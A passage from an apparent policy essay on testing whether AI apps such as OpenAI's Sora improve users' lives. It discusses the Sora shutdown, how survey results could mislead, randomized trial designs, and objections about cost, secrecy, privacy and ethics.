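OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from these polls. *The Sora feed philosophy* (OpenAI, 2026) lists views, likes, comments and remixes among the signals the feed might use to predict what people would like to see and build on. A feed can use such signals without aiming to maximise time spent, but OpenAI didn't publish how it weights them.

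The Sora app closed before it could be properly tested against Altman's question. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, six days before the first public users would have had six months of use to look back on. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the date the app and website shut down. By then, only people who had joined in the first four weeks could have answered the question as Altman had put it.

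The reasons OpenAI gave for closing Sora were unrelated to the pledge. It told Axios that it wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Axios also noted that downloads had fallen 45% by January. OpenAI's public farewell, quoted in MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), gave no reason. The closure therefore doesn't show that Sora failed Altman's test or that OpenAI kept its promise to act on a failure. OpenAI says it will permanently delete data associated with people's use of Sora, which could make it impossible to find out later.

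The test would have needed more detail in any case, because Altman didn't say who counted as a user. Suppose OpenAI surveyed 1,000 people who had downloaded the app, 400 replied, and 240 of those said their lives were better. That is 60% of the replies but 24% of the people surveyed, and the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 84%. A majority test also ignores how much better or worse off people feel. The app would pass if 51% felt slightly better off and 49% felt much worse, but fail if 45% felt better off and the rest noticed no difference.

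Users would also have had to guess what their lives would have been like without Sora. Because OpenAI let people in by invitation, it could have reduced the guesswork by drawing lots to decide who got in first, then asking those users and the people still waiting the same questions about their lives three months later. Since OpenAI wanted people to join with their friends, it would have been better to draw whole groups of friends. Otherwise, people still waiting might have felt left out by friends already using the app, which would have made Sora look better than it was.

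### Is this too much to ask?

Companies might object to the cost of such trials. Paying 3,900 participants $50 each would cost about $200,000, and training a second version could cost far more. But a company may already have a suitable second version, such as one that raised return visits but that it refused to launch. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the GPT-4o update that became HH, so keeping alternatives may be harder than producing them.

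Small companies have a better case for providing less evidence. A company whose app has 5,000 users can't recruit most of them for a trial, but it can run a few hundred test conversations and limit its claim to what the app does when people say goodbye. The FTC considers the cost of evidence when it decides how much a firm needs. A company that can't afford to test a benefit can still sell its product without advertising that benefit.

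Trade secrecy is a more serious objection for claims about objectives. A competitor could copy a published reward formula, and people who post on a feed could use it to push their videos up the ranking. The company could publish the types of signals and their rough order of importance, and let an outside auditor check the exact weights and the launch log. The FTC already asks for companies' evidence in private, which is a precedent for confidential checks. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, so the company should at least publish who chose the auditor and what the auditor saw and concluded. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding trial results, which don't reveal how to build the product.

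The trial above doesn't require anyone to read people's conversations with chatbots, which can be very private. The analyst needs only survey answers and counts of use, linked by a code instead of a name. OpenAI's work with the MIT Media Lab is a partial model, because it combined data on ordinary use with a controlled trial. But a company that helps analyse its own product can't provide the independence of an outside analyst. Reports on rare harms need extra care, since a table with three people in it might identify one of them.

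Deliberately giving people a version of a chatbot that may be worse for them is uncomfortable. Companies already do this in A/B tests, usually without asking each user, so a trial with informed consent would be more respectful than normal practice. The trial should still exclude children and people in crisis, let anyone leave without losing their payment, and stop early if one group is clearly being harmed.

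If a company considers its engagement version too harmful to give to 2,000 consenting adults, it shouldn't run the trial. It could instead test a milder version, or randomly offer people firm limits on their use, and then make a narrower claim.
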